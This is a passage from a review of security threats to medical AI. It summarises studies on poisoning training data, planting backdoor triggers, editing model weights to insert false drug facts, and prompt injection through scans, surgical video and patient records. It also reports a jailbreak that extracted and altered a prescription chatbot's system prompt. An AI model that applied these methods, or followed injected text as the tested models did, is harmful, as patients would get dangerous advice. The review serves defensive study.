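Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested both steps. Their attacker uses automated software to post comments under other people's web pages. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages, then ran the pages through the cleaning steps behind Dolma 3, an open training collection. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters for form, language and quality passed 5.5% of the pages that still contained them:

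0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final collection would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, which software could automate. The filters removed most of the poison by discarding whole pages and did little to recognize the poison itself, since pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. The same analysis ruled out advertisements as a route because the stored pages don't include their text.

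Graf and colleagues then trained models on text with planted comparisons that favoured one company over a rival, using three pairs of companies, including the vaccine makers Pfizer and Moderna. They measured how often a model gave the higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's company. With 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters did so 63.7% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean one. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean conversations and safety examples, the gap shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. Larger models lost more of the effect. At the highest poisoning rate, 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of it after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

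This is a good reason to doubt that a 4.8% rise would carry over to a finished chatbot. However, Alber and colleagues fine-tuned a model trained with 0.1% poison on 16,407 medical questions and answers, and found no significant drop in harmful passages. The studies used different fine-tuning data and measured different things, so it is still unclear how well planted medical claims survive fine-tuning.

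Commercial models are also much larger than any of these. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of poisoned documents an attack needed barely changed, although the largest model had over 40 times as much training text as the smallest. Graf and colleagues put the number at about 250. If the same were true of medical facts, size would offer little protection, and the percentage of training text an attacker needed to poison would keep falling as training sets grew.

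Souly and colleagues' result may not hold for medical facts. They planted backdoors, hidden rules that make a model misbehave when a trigger appears in the input. A trigger can be a phrase that rarely occurs in ordinary text, so the clean data contains little to contradict the rule. But clean data does contain pages that contradict a false claim about vaccines, and a larger collection contains more of them. In the published work discussed here, nobody has repeated the medical experiment on a model the size of a leading commercial one. For tools that look up documents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* considers malicious instructions in those documents a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

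### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

Poisoning the fine-tuning data requires more access. The attacker has to contribute to that data or prepare it, or fine-tune a model and distribute it as ready for use. But a small number of examples can change the model's behaviour a great deal.

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used 1,200 discharge notes from a hospital's critical care units, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. For every note, GPT-4 wrote one sound and one harmful answer to each of three questions: whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, what drug to prescribe and which tests to order. The harmful answers advised against the vaccine for a plausible-sounding medical reason, added ibuprofen and warfarin (which together raise the risk of bleeding), or ordered a series of unnecessary scans. The researchers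 fine-tuned models on either the sound or the harmful answers. They also tried an attack that leaves the model's parameters unchanged, in which the operator of a service adds a hidden malicious instruction to each user's question.

The table shows how often GPT-4o made each recommendation for the test patients.

| Recommendation | Fine-tuned on sound answers | Fine-tuned on harmful answers | Original model | Original model with malicious instruction |
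|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 88.1% | 6.5% |
| Dangerous drug pair | 0.5% | 60.2% | 1.0% | 61.2% |
| Ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% | 43.3% | 93.5% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 64.2% | 90.0% |
| X-ray | 71.5% | 98.0% | 60.2% | 89.6% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 29.9% | 93.5% |

The other models in the study, which included GPT-4 and several from Meta's Llama family, changed in much the same way after fine-tuning on harmful answers. The fine-tuned models also gave bad advice on patient summaries from published case reports, a source they had not seen in training.

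The researchers then mixed sound and harmful examples in different proportions. On all three tasks, the models gave the advice the attacker wanted more often as the harmful share increased. The effect levelled off at about 75% harmful examples for CT scans and X-rays, but kept growing for vaccines and ultrasound. These shares are far larger than 0.001%, but the fine-tuning set was very small. The two attacks are similar in absolute numbers, with 2,000 false articles in one and up to 1,000 harmful answers per task in the other.

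Newer and larger models were no safer. Llama-3.3 was more vulnerable than the older Llama-2 models, and GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4. *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) covers 23 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports that larger ones were more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data. OpenAI has since replaced the GPT models Yang and colleagues tested.

An outsider may be able to carry out such an attack by contributing data. Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, imagine two people contributing counselling conversations, one as the client and the other as the counsellor. The client's lines include a trigger, and the counsellor then steers towards a treatment the pair want to promote. The researchers simulated this with two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and poisoned fewer than 10%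 of the turns. An ordinary phrase from a later client could then set off the steering, which continued over several turns even when the client's replies varied. The models otherwise worked largely as before.

The data filters that Xia and colleagues tested kept nearly all the poisoned conversations. This is unsurprising, since the researchers had chosen small changes that fitted the surrounding lines. A filter that looks for offensive or garbled text is unlikely to flag a polite recommendation of the wrong treatment.

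### Editing the weights of a finished model

An attacker who can download a model can plant a false fact in it without tampering with the training data, by changing the model's weights (the parameters that multiply its inputs). The attacker could then upload the altered model to a public repository under an innocent description. Many hospitals and research groups get open models from these repositories.

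Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, did this by changing about 1.1% of a model's weights, all in one layer. The method treats the layer as a memory. A list of numbers k stands for a subject, such as insulin, and multiplying it by the layer's weight matrix W produces another list, v, with information about that subject. The attacker uses gradient descent to find a new list, v*, that makes the model complete a sentence with the false fact. In its simplest form, the edit is then

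W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*, so the layer now returns the false information about insulin. For any subject whose list is at right angles to k, the added term is zero and the layer's output stays the same. In practice, the lists for related subjects overlap, so an edit can also change the output for them.

The researchers tested 1,025 false biomedical statements. After an edit, the true completion became less probable on average and the false one much more probable, even when they reworded the sentence. They also taught the model GPT-J that nitroprusside, a drug for lowering blood pressure, treats high blood sugar, and it repeated the claim confidently in new contexts. Yet its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, did not change. In a harder test, they planted 1,048 false statements in Llama-3, all related to questions from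 the US medical licensing exam. The edited model's answers differed from the original's on 36.0% of the questions, so many of the edits had no visible effect on this test.

Other studies suggest that edits are less precise than this. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, tried to add correct medical facts to three models with six editing methods, and nearly every method worked less than half the time. One of the methods, ROME, also makes a single change of this kind to a layer. On one set of exam questions, a Llama model edited with ROME correctly answered 37.0% of the targeted questions and only 63.0% of the unrelated questions it had answered correctly before the edit. Some of those earlier answers were probably lucky guesses, which would exaggerate the loss. Correcting an exam answer may also be harder than replacing one simple association.

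*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (Das, Tariq and colleagues, 2024) compared weight editing with fine-tuning on poisoned data in BioGPT, a small biomedical model. One aim was to make the model recommend mesna instead of Tylenol for pain in breast cancer patients. Both attacks could insert the wrong drug, but the edited models wrote less coherent answers than the fine-tuned ones. An attacker who edits weights needs no training data but risks damage that a user might notice.

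### Why medical benchmarks missed the poisoning

Alber and colleagues tested their models on common benchmarks for medical language models, including MedQA (questions from medical licensing exams) and PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts). The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones. Models this small probably score poorly on such tests even without poisoning, which leaves less room for a drop.

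That explanation does not work for GPT-4o, which scored around 80% on MedQA in the study by Yang and colleagues. It scored 78.9% after fine-tuning on harmful vaccine advice and 81.9% after fine-tuning on sound advice. For drug advice, the scores were 80.2% for the harmful version and 80.8% for the clean one, and the version trained to recommend unnecessary scans did slightly better than its clean counterpart. On PubMedQA, however, harmful drug advice lowered the score from 67.7% to 61.2%, more than chance would easily explain. But a hospital would have only the poisoned model, and a score of 61.2% would not look suspicious because the clean versions scored between 61.6% and 67.7%.

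The English MedQA test has 1,273 questions. If five of them concern the poisoned subject and the model gets all five wrong, its score falls by 0.4 percentage points, well within the standard error of 1.1 points that Yang and colleagues report. Other forms of poisoning can escape notice in the same way. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining existing models on plausible falsehoods. When at least half of the material on a fact was false, more than 55% of the answers changed from correct to false, while overall performance held up.

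The tests that revealed the poisoning covered the poisoned subjects. Alber and colleagues had people judge free text about the chosen medical terms. Yang and colleagues counted how often poisoned and clean models recommended the vaccine, drugs and scans for real patients' notes. Han, Nebelung and colleagues compared the probabilities of the true and false versions of each planted fact. All three teams knew what the attacker had changed, but a hospital would have to guess, perhaps starting with the drugs and procedures that someone could profit from. It would also need reliable reviewers, since GPT-4 could almost never tell the harmful answers from the sound ones when Yang and colleagues tried it.

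Asking directly for a fact may not be enough either. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, taught eight models false capital cities, such as Berlin for France. They then used a game in which a fixed rule picked the capital from eight cities using the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. On direct questions, the models ranked the false capital above the true one at least 95.8% of the time, but false picks in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Conversely, in the smallest model, at a lower dose, 26 of the 63 picks that changed from the true capital to the false one were for countries whose true capital the model still ranked first on direct questions. A medical test should therefore cover both the fact itself and decisions that depend on it, such as choosing a treatment for a described patient.

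### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed screening a model's answers, which can be done without knowing whether anyone has poisoned the model. Their program uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triplet of two terms and the relationship between them. The graph has 416,302 triplets covering 21,706 medical concepts, drawn from PubMed.

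GPT-4 turns the claims in an answer into triplets. A second model finds the closest terms in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". The program accepts a claim if the graph contains the resulting triplet and flags it if not. It reverses this rule for negative statements. For example, the graph has no triplet in which aspirin treats a stroke caused by bleeding, so the program accepts the statement that aspirin does not treat one.

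The program caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The supplement reports an overall accuracy of 78.1%. Together, these figures imply that about 71% of the passages were harmful and that the program wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. If only 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, the program would catch 92 of them at the same rates but also flag roughly 5,600 harmless answers. It could help a reviewer who already suspects a model, but a hospital could hardly use it in this form to screen every answer. One likely cause of the false alarms is that the program can't distinguish false claims from true ones missing from the graph.

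In the same study, two simpler defences did not significantly reduce harmful answers. One told the poisoned models to follow evidence-based medicine and avoid harm, and the other gave them the PubMed abstract closest to each question. These models had not been trained to follow instructions, though, so both defences might work better in a finished chatbot.

### Finding and repairing a poisoned model

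A defender can also look for signs of tampering in the model's weights. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful answers produced larger changes to the weights than fine-tuning on sound ones. Shrinking the largest changes cut the success rate of the X-ray attack on Llama-3.3 from 100% to 72%, but did less against some other attacks. A defender without a clean version of the model for comparison would also find it hard to tell which weights are unusually large.

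Rewording the questions helped more with GPT-4o, lowering the success of poisoned fine-tuning by about 43% on average. When the attacker had also trained the model on reworded questions, the reduction was only about 10%. A hospital could still ask the same question in several ways and look for inconsistent advice, but consistent answers would not prove that a model has not been poisoned.

Edited weights are no easier to detect. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that detectors do not generalize well and that edits are difficult to undo without the original model. For backdoors, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 poisoned models in *ToxScreen*. Researchers can use them to test whether a defender who has the weights but not the training data can recover the trigger.

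Retraining a poisoned model on the correct facts can fail in a way that direct questions do not reveal. Tian and Rizoiu retrained models in which false capitals had replaced the true ones. The retrained models ranked the true capital first at least 96.4% of the time, but in the game they picked it only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Clean models with the same extra training picked it 88.4% of the time. In another experiment, where the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, the retrained models still picked it 82.7% of the time. A hospital that finds a poisoned model would do better to go back to a copy from before the attack, if it has one, than to rely on correcting the false facts.

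## Hidden instructions and false statements in what a language model reads

Poisoning and weight editing change the model itself. An attacker can instead change what the model reads, by getting a few sentences into a scan, a patient's notes or a web page. In prompt injection, those sentences contain instructions, and the model follows them instead of the user's. The attacker needs no access to the model's parameters and no mathematics. A false statement in the same place can do similar damage without giving any instruction, and someone may have written it by mistake.

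### Why a model can mistake data for a command

A hospital might use a language model to summarize referral letters. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions to list each patient's diagnoses and drugs. A doctor types a request, and the hospital's software adds the letter. The model receives all three as one sequence of tokens and computes every word of its reply from the whole sequence. Markers show where the letter begins and ends, but they are also tokens. An instruction in the letter to leave out a drug therefore reaches the model in the same form as the developer's instructions.

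Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over other text. This makes the model more likely to ignore the sentence in the letter, but doesn't guarantee it. Older software had a similar flaw, which let people run commands on a website's database by typing them into a form. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Current language models have no separate channel for data.

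The same applies to pictures, which a vision-language model converts into numbers that join the sequence. Because these models can read text in images, words in a picture can work much like typed ones. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, which means nothing to a person, injected text is ordinary language that anyone who noticed it could read.

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of security in health systems, distinguishes direct injection, where the user types the instructions, from indirect injection, where the instructions are in something the model reads on the user's behalf. The user is therefore usually the victim of an indirect injection. The review treats jailbreaking as a related attack in which a user tries to get past a model's safeguards with role-play or unusual phrasing.

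### Points of entry in a hospital

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, describe two ways an attacker could change what a model reads. Many scans come from outside the hospital, on a disc the patient brings or through a server shared with another clinic, so text could be added to an image before the file reaches the hospital's own security. Hospitals will also mostly rely on models run by outside companies, and a malicious browser extension could alter a doctor's request before it leaves the computer.

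In an operating theatre, the weak point is the link between the camera system and the model, especially if the model runs in the cloud. An intruder on that link could write text onto the video.

Attackers can also reach a model through documents. Many medical tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a library of guidelines or papers and adds the closest matches to the prompt. An attacker who can alter a page in the library can reach everyone whose question brings up that page. Clinicians also copy text from old notes into new ones, so a planted sentence can spread through a patient's record. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) points out that an ordinary break-in that alters a hospital database can become an injection attack once a model reads the database.

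The experiments on these routes mostly begin after the text has arrived. They measure how often an attack works once the model has the text in front of it. The risk to a hospital also depends on how often that happens:

risk of harm = chance that the text reaches the model × chance that it then causes harm

The published work discussed here has no good estimate of how common prompt injection attacks are. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* that there is little evidence on this.

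### Cancers missed because of text in an image

Clusmann and colleagues used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer: three each of liver CT scans, liver MRI scans, liver ultrasound scans, skin photographs, endoscopy pictures and stained tissue slides. The researchers asked four vision-language models to describe the images and fill in a template. In 594 attacks, they added a short instruction to report that the organ was healthy. They placed it in the typed request, in the image itself or in another image just before it. A physician marked whether the answers missed the cancer.

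| Model | Cancers missed without attack | Cancers missed with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Tiny text and text almost the same shade as the background, which a person would probably overlook, worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was much less effective on the two Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of cancers when the text was clear and 14% when it was faint. It missed 35% with no attack, so the lower figure for faint text suggests that results from 18 patients can vary widely by chance. Text in the preceding image was less effective than text in the image being examined.

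None of the models was good enough at finding cancer to use without a doctor, and newer ones have since replaced them all. The study also had no images of healthy patients, so it couldn't show whether injected text makes a model report cancer that isn't there.

### Dangerous advice in a conversation

Prompt injection can also change the medical advice a model gives patients. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient describes a complaint and asks for treatment. They ran each scenario on three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), three times with an attack and three times without one as a control, for a total of 216 conversations.

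In the attacked conversations, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's third message. For milder scenarios, such as getting the model to recommend red ginseng for diabetes, the added text drew on details the patient had already given. For the most dangerous ones, it cited invented studies or guidelines. One of these attacks was meant to make the model recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea.

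The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 controls (3.7%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave it every time. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 attacked conversations and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. The simulated patient then asked about safety, and in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations the next reply still contained the unsafe advice. For opioids, the attack did not cause all of this persistence, since 10 of 36 control replies at that point were also mildly inappropriate.

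The paper's success rates by level of harm are less reliable. It lists five scenarios of extreme harm, which would make 45 attacked conversations at nine per scenario, but it reports results for 36.

In October 2025, the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models. They simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that added hidden instructions to the first message. The attack succeeded in five of five runs on GPT-5, five of five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. No control run produced the recommendation. In the one failed attack, Claude's replies at first reflected the injected text and then corrected it.

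Five runs per model are enough to show that the attack can work. If its true success rate were 50%, five successes in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. But five runs are too few to rank the models or to tell whether the true rate is nearer 70% or 100%. The runs also involved only one drug, and the attacker had full control of the message.

### False readings in surgical video

Zhang and colleagues collected 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies and gave four models eight tasks. Three were to find a sponge, a needle or a specimen bag left in the patient's body. The other five were to detect bleeding, detect polyps, name the phase of the operation, grade the surgeon's handling of tissue, and judge whether a surgeon removing a gallbladder had exposed the anatomy well enough to cut safely.

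The researchers ran every clip without interference and then attacked it in several ways. One attack put a false sentence in the typed question. Others put a small box in the corner of the video, which looked like a detection program's status display and showed the wrong result. The box appeared in the first frame, the last frame, the first half of the clip or all of it. The table shows average accuracy for some of these conditions.

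| Model | No attack | False sentence in question | Box in first frame | Box throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 22% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 16% |

A single frame, which lasts one twenty-fifth of a second in most of these clips, lowered the accuracy of every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant, and its output occasionally included a warning that the text did not fit the video.

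Every clip in the main test's detection tasks contained the object, polyp or bleeding that the model had to find, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. To correct for this, a separate test used ten clips with bleeding and ten without. A box with a false report of no bleeding lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy on the bleeding clips from 80% to 50%. A box with a false report of bleeding lowered Qwen's accuracy on the clips without bleeding from 70% to 3%. False text can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed bleeding.

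Surgeons might not notice the text. When the researchers disguised it as a readout from the operating equipment, it misled GPT-o4-mini-high as often as the obvious box did. The disguise weakened the attack on the other three models.

The researchers also asked the models to reason step by step, judging the colour, flow, source and amount of any blood before giving a verdict. Under attack, these intermediate judgments also went wrong, especially those about flow and amount. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the false text changes how the model perceives the scene, not just its final answer. But written reasoning is not a direct record of a model's calculations, and the steps might only have matched a conclusion taken from the false text.

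Reasoning did not reliably protect the models. With reasoning, accuracy under attack rose from 42% to 67% for Qwen, fell from 50% to 37% for GPT-o4-mini-high and stayed at 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures come from ten clips with three runs each, so the fall for GPT-o4-mini-high amounts to about four answers. That model also did somewhat worse with reasoning when there was no attack.

### False statements without a command

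The text in the surgical videos stated a wrong finding and gave no instructions, although Zhang and colleagues call it prompt injection. Researchers use the term loosely, but the difference matters for defence. An instruction changes the model's task, while a false statement gives the model wrong information for the same task. A scan has no reason to contain instructions to software, so a filter can look for them. But a patient's record consists largely of statements, and a false one can look exactly like a true one. False statements can also occur without an attacker, such as when a clinician mistypes a drug name or copies an error from an old note.

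Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, measured how often models elaborate on a false detail in what they read. Physicians checked 300 short patient descriptions, each containing one made-up laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. Six models elaborated on the made-up detail in 50% to 82% of their answers, depending on the model and settings. Making the output less random did not lower this rate. A prompt designed to discourage models from making things up lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%.

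The same group later tested GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). The model adopted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs, more than GPT-4o had. With one cautionary prompt, the rate fell to 7.67%, a much larger drop than GPT-4o's.

A larger study appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that it put more than 3.4 million prompts to 20 models. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes the study's three sources of false claims: real discharge summaries with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and cases invented by physicians. One altered summary told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice. Overall, the models accepted the false information in about 32% of cases, according to Open Source For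 You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*.

The rate was 46.1% for discharge summaries and 8.9% for Reddit posts. The researchers attribute the gap to confident clinical language, which is plausible, but the two sources also contained different claims. The models' training data probably included web pages correcting many of the Reddit myths, but it can't have included corrections of a recommendation that a doctor made up for the study.

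Better evidence that wording matters comes from a comparison within the study, in which the researchers presented claims in neutral form and with ten kinds of faulty argument. Models were almost 20 percentage points less likely to accept a claim when told that many people believed it, perhaps because they associate that argument with misinformation. They were more likely to accept a claim when told that a senior clinician had confirmed it. Training on medical text did not generally make models safer. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

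GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, whereas it had elaborated on 53% of the invented details in the earlier study. The figures aren't directly comparable because the studies scored different things. A model may also recognize a false claim when someone asks about it but go along with the same claim when it is background to another question. *When helpfulness backfires* found a similar gap when it tested five models with requests that rested on a false distinction between equivalent drugs. The models complied in up to 100% of cases, even when they had the knowledge to see that the request made no sense.

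### Warnings, filters and second opinions

The simplest defence is to add a warning to the prompt. Clusmann and colleagues added a reminder to follow the highest ethical standards. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this reduced successful attacks from 35 of 54 scenarios (64.8%) to 15 (27.8%), but it made no significant difference to the other three models. They also had a second copy of each model look for malicious content and review the first answer. This did not significantly reduce successful attacks on any model.

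Developers have also built systems in which several language models discuss a case before deciding. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested two such systems on 591 questions from the US medical licensing exam. For each question, they picked a wrong answer at random and added a passage arguing for it. Two of the eight kinds of passage gave the model an instruction, and the other six used persuasion. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer changed from the right one to the wrong one they had picked.

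With the model Qwen3.8-27B, attacks succeeded 28.7% of the time against a single model and 26.8% and 21.7% of the time against the two teams. With Llama-3.3-70B, attacks succeeded more often against the team (60.9%) than against the single model (52.2%). Discussion can correct a mistake that only one member makes, but here every member had read the same false passage. In the Llama team, most members agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and in almost two-thirds with one.

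Filters were much better at catching instructions than persuasion. Sakib and colleagues looked for the best existing defence against each kind of attack on one of the teams. The best defences stopped both kinds of instruction, but a note claiming that specialists agreed on the wrong answer still succeeded 31% of the time with Qwen and 44% with Llama. PromptArmor, the strongest filter overall, flagged no passages in two other test sets of persuasive text.

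One of those sets is *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a benchmark of 9,697 cases. Only 1,226 are attacks, and the rest are ordinary or borderline questions that can be used to check whether a defence makes normal answers worse. The false text is in the user's question in 644 attacks and in a retrieved document in 582. Cleaning up retrieved documents doesn't remove false text from a question, so a hospital needs to know which route its defence covers.

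The benchmark also rates the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. Across 13 models, attacks through documents produced a larger share of moderately harmful answers than attacks through the question did. A defence that reduced harmful answers overall did not always reduce the severe ones. The published rates are probably too high, because a language model rated the answers and the researchers counted its output as "unsafe" whenever they couldn't read it, which happened 27% of the time.

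### Checking a claim against the patient's findings

Sakib and colleagues found that models often followed a false passage that they could identify as unsupported. After a model gave the attacker's answer, the researchers asked it separately whether the patient's symptoms and test results supported the passage. In 84% to 89% of these cases, the answer was no.

They turned this into a defence that runs after the system has given its answer:

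1. A small model labels every sentence in the record as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or as a judgment, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
2. A larger model checks whether any of the judgments supports the system's answer. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model compares each judgment with the findings alone, without seeing the system's answer.
4. The program deletes the judgments that fail, and the system answers again.

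Separating the sentences prevents a false claim from serving as evidence for itself. On the exam questions, the defence reduced successful attacks to between 3.7% and 7.4% and cost about $2 per 1,000 records. It did less well on MPIB's free-text answers, lowering the harmful share from 26.5% to 14.1% for one of the Qwen teams.

With the defence in place, an attacker who could see each answer and rewrite the passage up to five times still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without it. A false laboratory value also gets past the defence, because it relies on the findings being true.

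The defence can also discard good advice. Adding a specialist's correct note to the exam questions raised one Qwen team's accuracy from 89% to 98%, but with the defence it was 93%. On a harder set of questions, a correct note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence cut it to 52%. Because the model keeps only judgments it can confirm, it tends to discard a specialist's opinion on questions it can't answer itself. A hospital would have to decide whether it is more concerned about false notes or about losing specialist advice.

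On records without injected text, the defence changed about 0.2% of correct answers. If it prevents errors in 23 of every 100 answers on attacked records, as it did for one Qwen team, it prevents more errors than it causes once roughly 1% of records contain injected text. However, the test records were exam questions, and real records are longer and messier.

Some protection has to come from outside the model. *Why Trust Your Agent?* argues for controls in the software that connects the model to data and tools, because a model cannot reliably pick out injected text. Zhang and colleagues suggest scanning video frames for unexpected text and securing the link from the camera. The digital signatures proposed for CT scans would also reveal text added to an image after capture. None of these measures would catch a false sentence that a clinician entered in good faith.

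### A prescription chatbot in Utah

In January 2026, Utah agreed to let the health company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The system can issue renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, according to a letter from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026).

That month the security firm Mindgard tested Doctronic's chatbot. Its researchers got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt and then accept changes to it. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) describes how they also gave the chatbot an invented regulatory bulletin, which it treated as real. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that they made it triple a patient's dose of the opioid OxyContin, recommend methamphetamine as a treatment and repeat conspiracy theories about vaccines. Mindgard said it had warned Doctronic in January and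 that the flaws were still there in March.

Doctronic's chief executives did not dispute that such manipulation was possible. According to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026), they replied that the weakness was already well known and that the chatbot could not change a prescription or prescribe a drug outside the company's approved list. If so, the list is a control outside the model that still works when someone has fooled it, but it would not protect a patient who acted on what the chatbot wrote.

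The researchers typed their text into the chat themselves, so this was a test of direct injection and jailbreaking, not of hidden text in a scan or a record. Indirect injection has been studied in the laboratory, but there has not yet been a comparable demonstration in a working hospital. The laboratory studies mostly used models that companies have since replaced. Sakib and colleagues tested a recent open model in October 2026, but not the leading commercial ones.

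## Who would gain from manipulating medical AI

The security researchers who manipulated Doctronic's chatbot wanted to expose its weaknesses. In ordinary medical practice in the United States, the most obvious motive for doing the same is payment. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued in a 2019 *Science* article that health care is a likely place for adversarial attacks to move from the laboratory into real use. They reasoned that large sums depend on algorithms' outputs, that doctors and hospitals already shape their records to influence those outputs, and that the models can be manipulated.

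### Payment and the shaping of records

American insurers process billions of claims a year, and their decisions direct trillions of dollars. They screen these claims with automated fraud detectors, which increasingly use machine learning. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start requiring a model to confirm some diagnoses before they paid. Anyone who could secretly control the model's output could then determine whether the insurer paid.

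Doctors and hospitals already shape their records. Upcoding means billing for a more expensive service than the one performed, and Finlayson and colleagues call it rampant. Some physicians exaggerate how long a patient was under anaesthesia. A dermatologist in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

Hospital records also seem to vary with who is paying. *Association of Medicare Enrollment With Increased Inpatient Coding Intensity* (2026) compares hospital stays of the same people before and after 65, when most Americans can join Medicare, the federal insurance program. Coding intensity, roughly how many diagnoses a hospital records and how serious they are, was higher under Medicare. The patients were also older by then, which could explain some of the difference.

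Doctors can shape a record without writing anything false. Metabolic syndrome is a cluster of conditions, such as high blood pressure and abnormal blood fats, that often accompanies obesity. According to Finlayson and colleagues, the website of the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the component diseases instead of the syndrome, because insurers would probably refuse to pay for the syndrome. In the article's example, an insurer refuses a truthful claim that lists metabolic syndrome, heart disease and obesity, but pays when the doctor replaces metabolic syndrome with high blood pressure, high cholesterol and high triglycerides, all of which the patient has.

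AAPC (2004), an association for medical coders, gave different advice in a newsletter. It blamed the obesity code for refusals and told doctors who were mainly treating the syndrome to list it first. Billing staff were working out by trial and error what the insurers' rules allowed.

The evidence that models can be manipulated comes from the 2018 experiment on three image models and from work outside medicine, where researchers have fooled almost every type of model, including very simple ones. Some attacks work without invisible noise. Rotating a photograph to a particular angle can change a classifier's answer, as can replacing words in a text with carefully chosen synonyms. A program could also search for the combination of billing codes that pays the most or is least likely to be refused.

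Adversarial attacks are possible and potentially profitable, but they aren't necessarily the easiest way to cheat. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that a dermatologist who wants an insurer to pay for unnecessary operations would probably start by sending photographs of other patients' moles. Altering pixels becomes worthwhile once the insurer checks that each picture shows the right patient. Such checks are feasible because the images can identify patients, but a slightly altered image would pass because it keeps the identifying features. How soon attacks appear may therefore depend on how well insurers block simpler fraud.

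### Doctors, drug companies and insurers as attackers

Some attackers might believe they were helping a patient. Insurers had begun to refuse opioid prescriptions based on risk scores. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs OxyContin but expects the model to reject the prescription. She could type a pattern of codes or phrases, chosen by an algorithm, that guarantees approval. In their hypothetical example, replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" and "chronic alcohol abuse" with "chronic alcohol dependence" changes a note's risk score from high to low.

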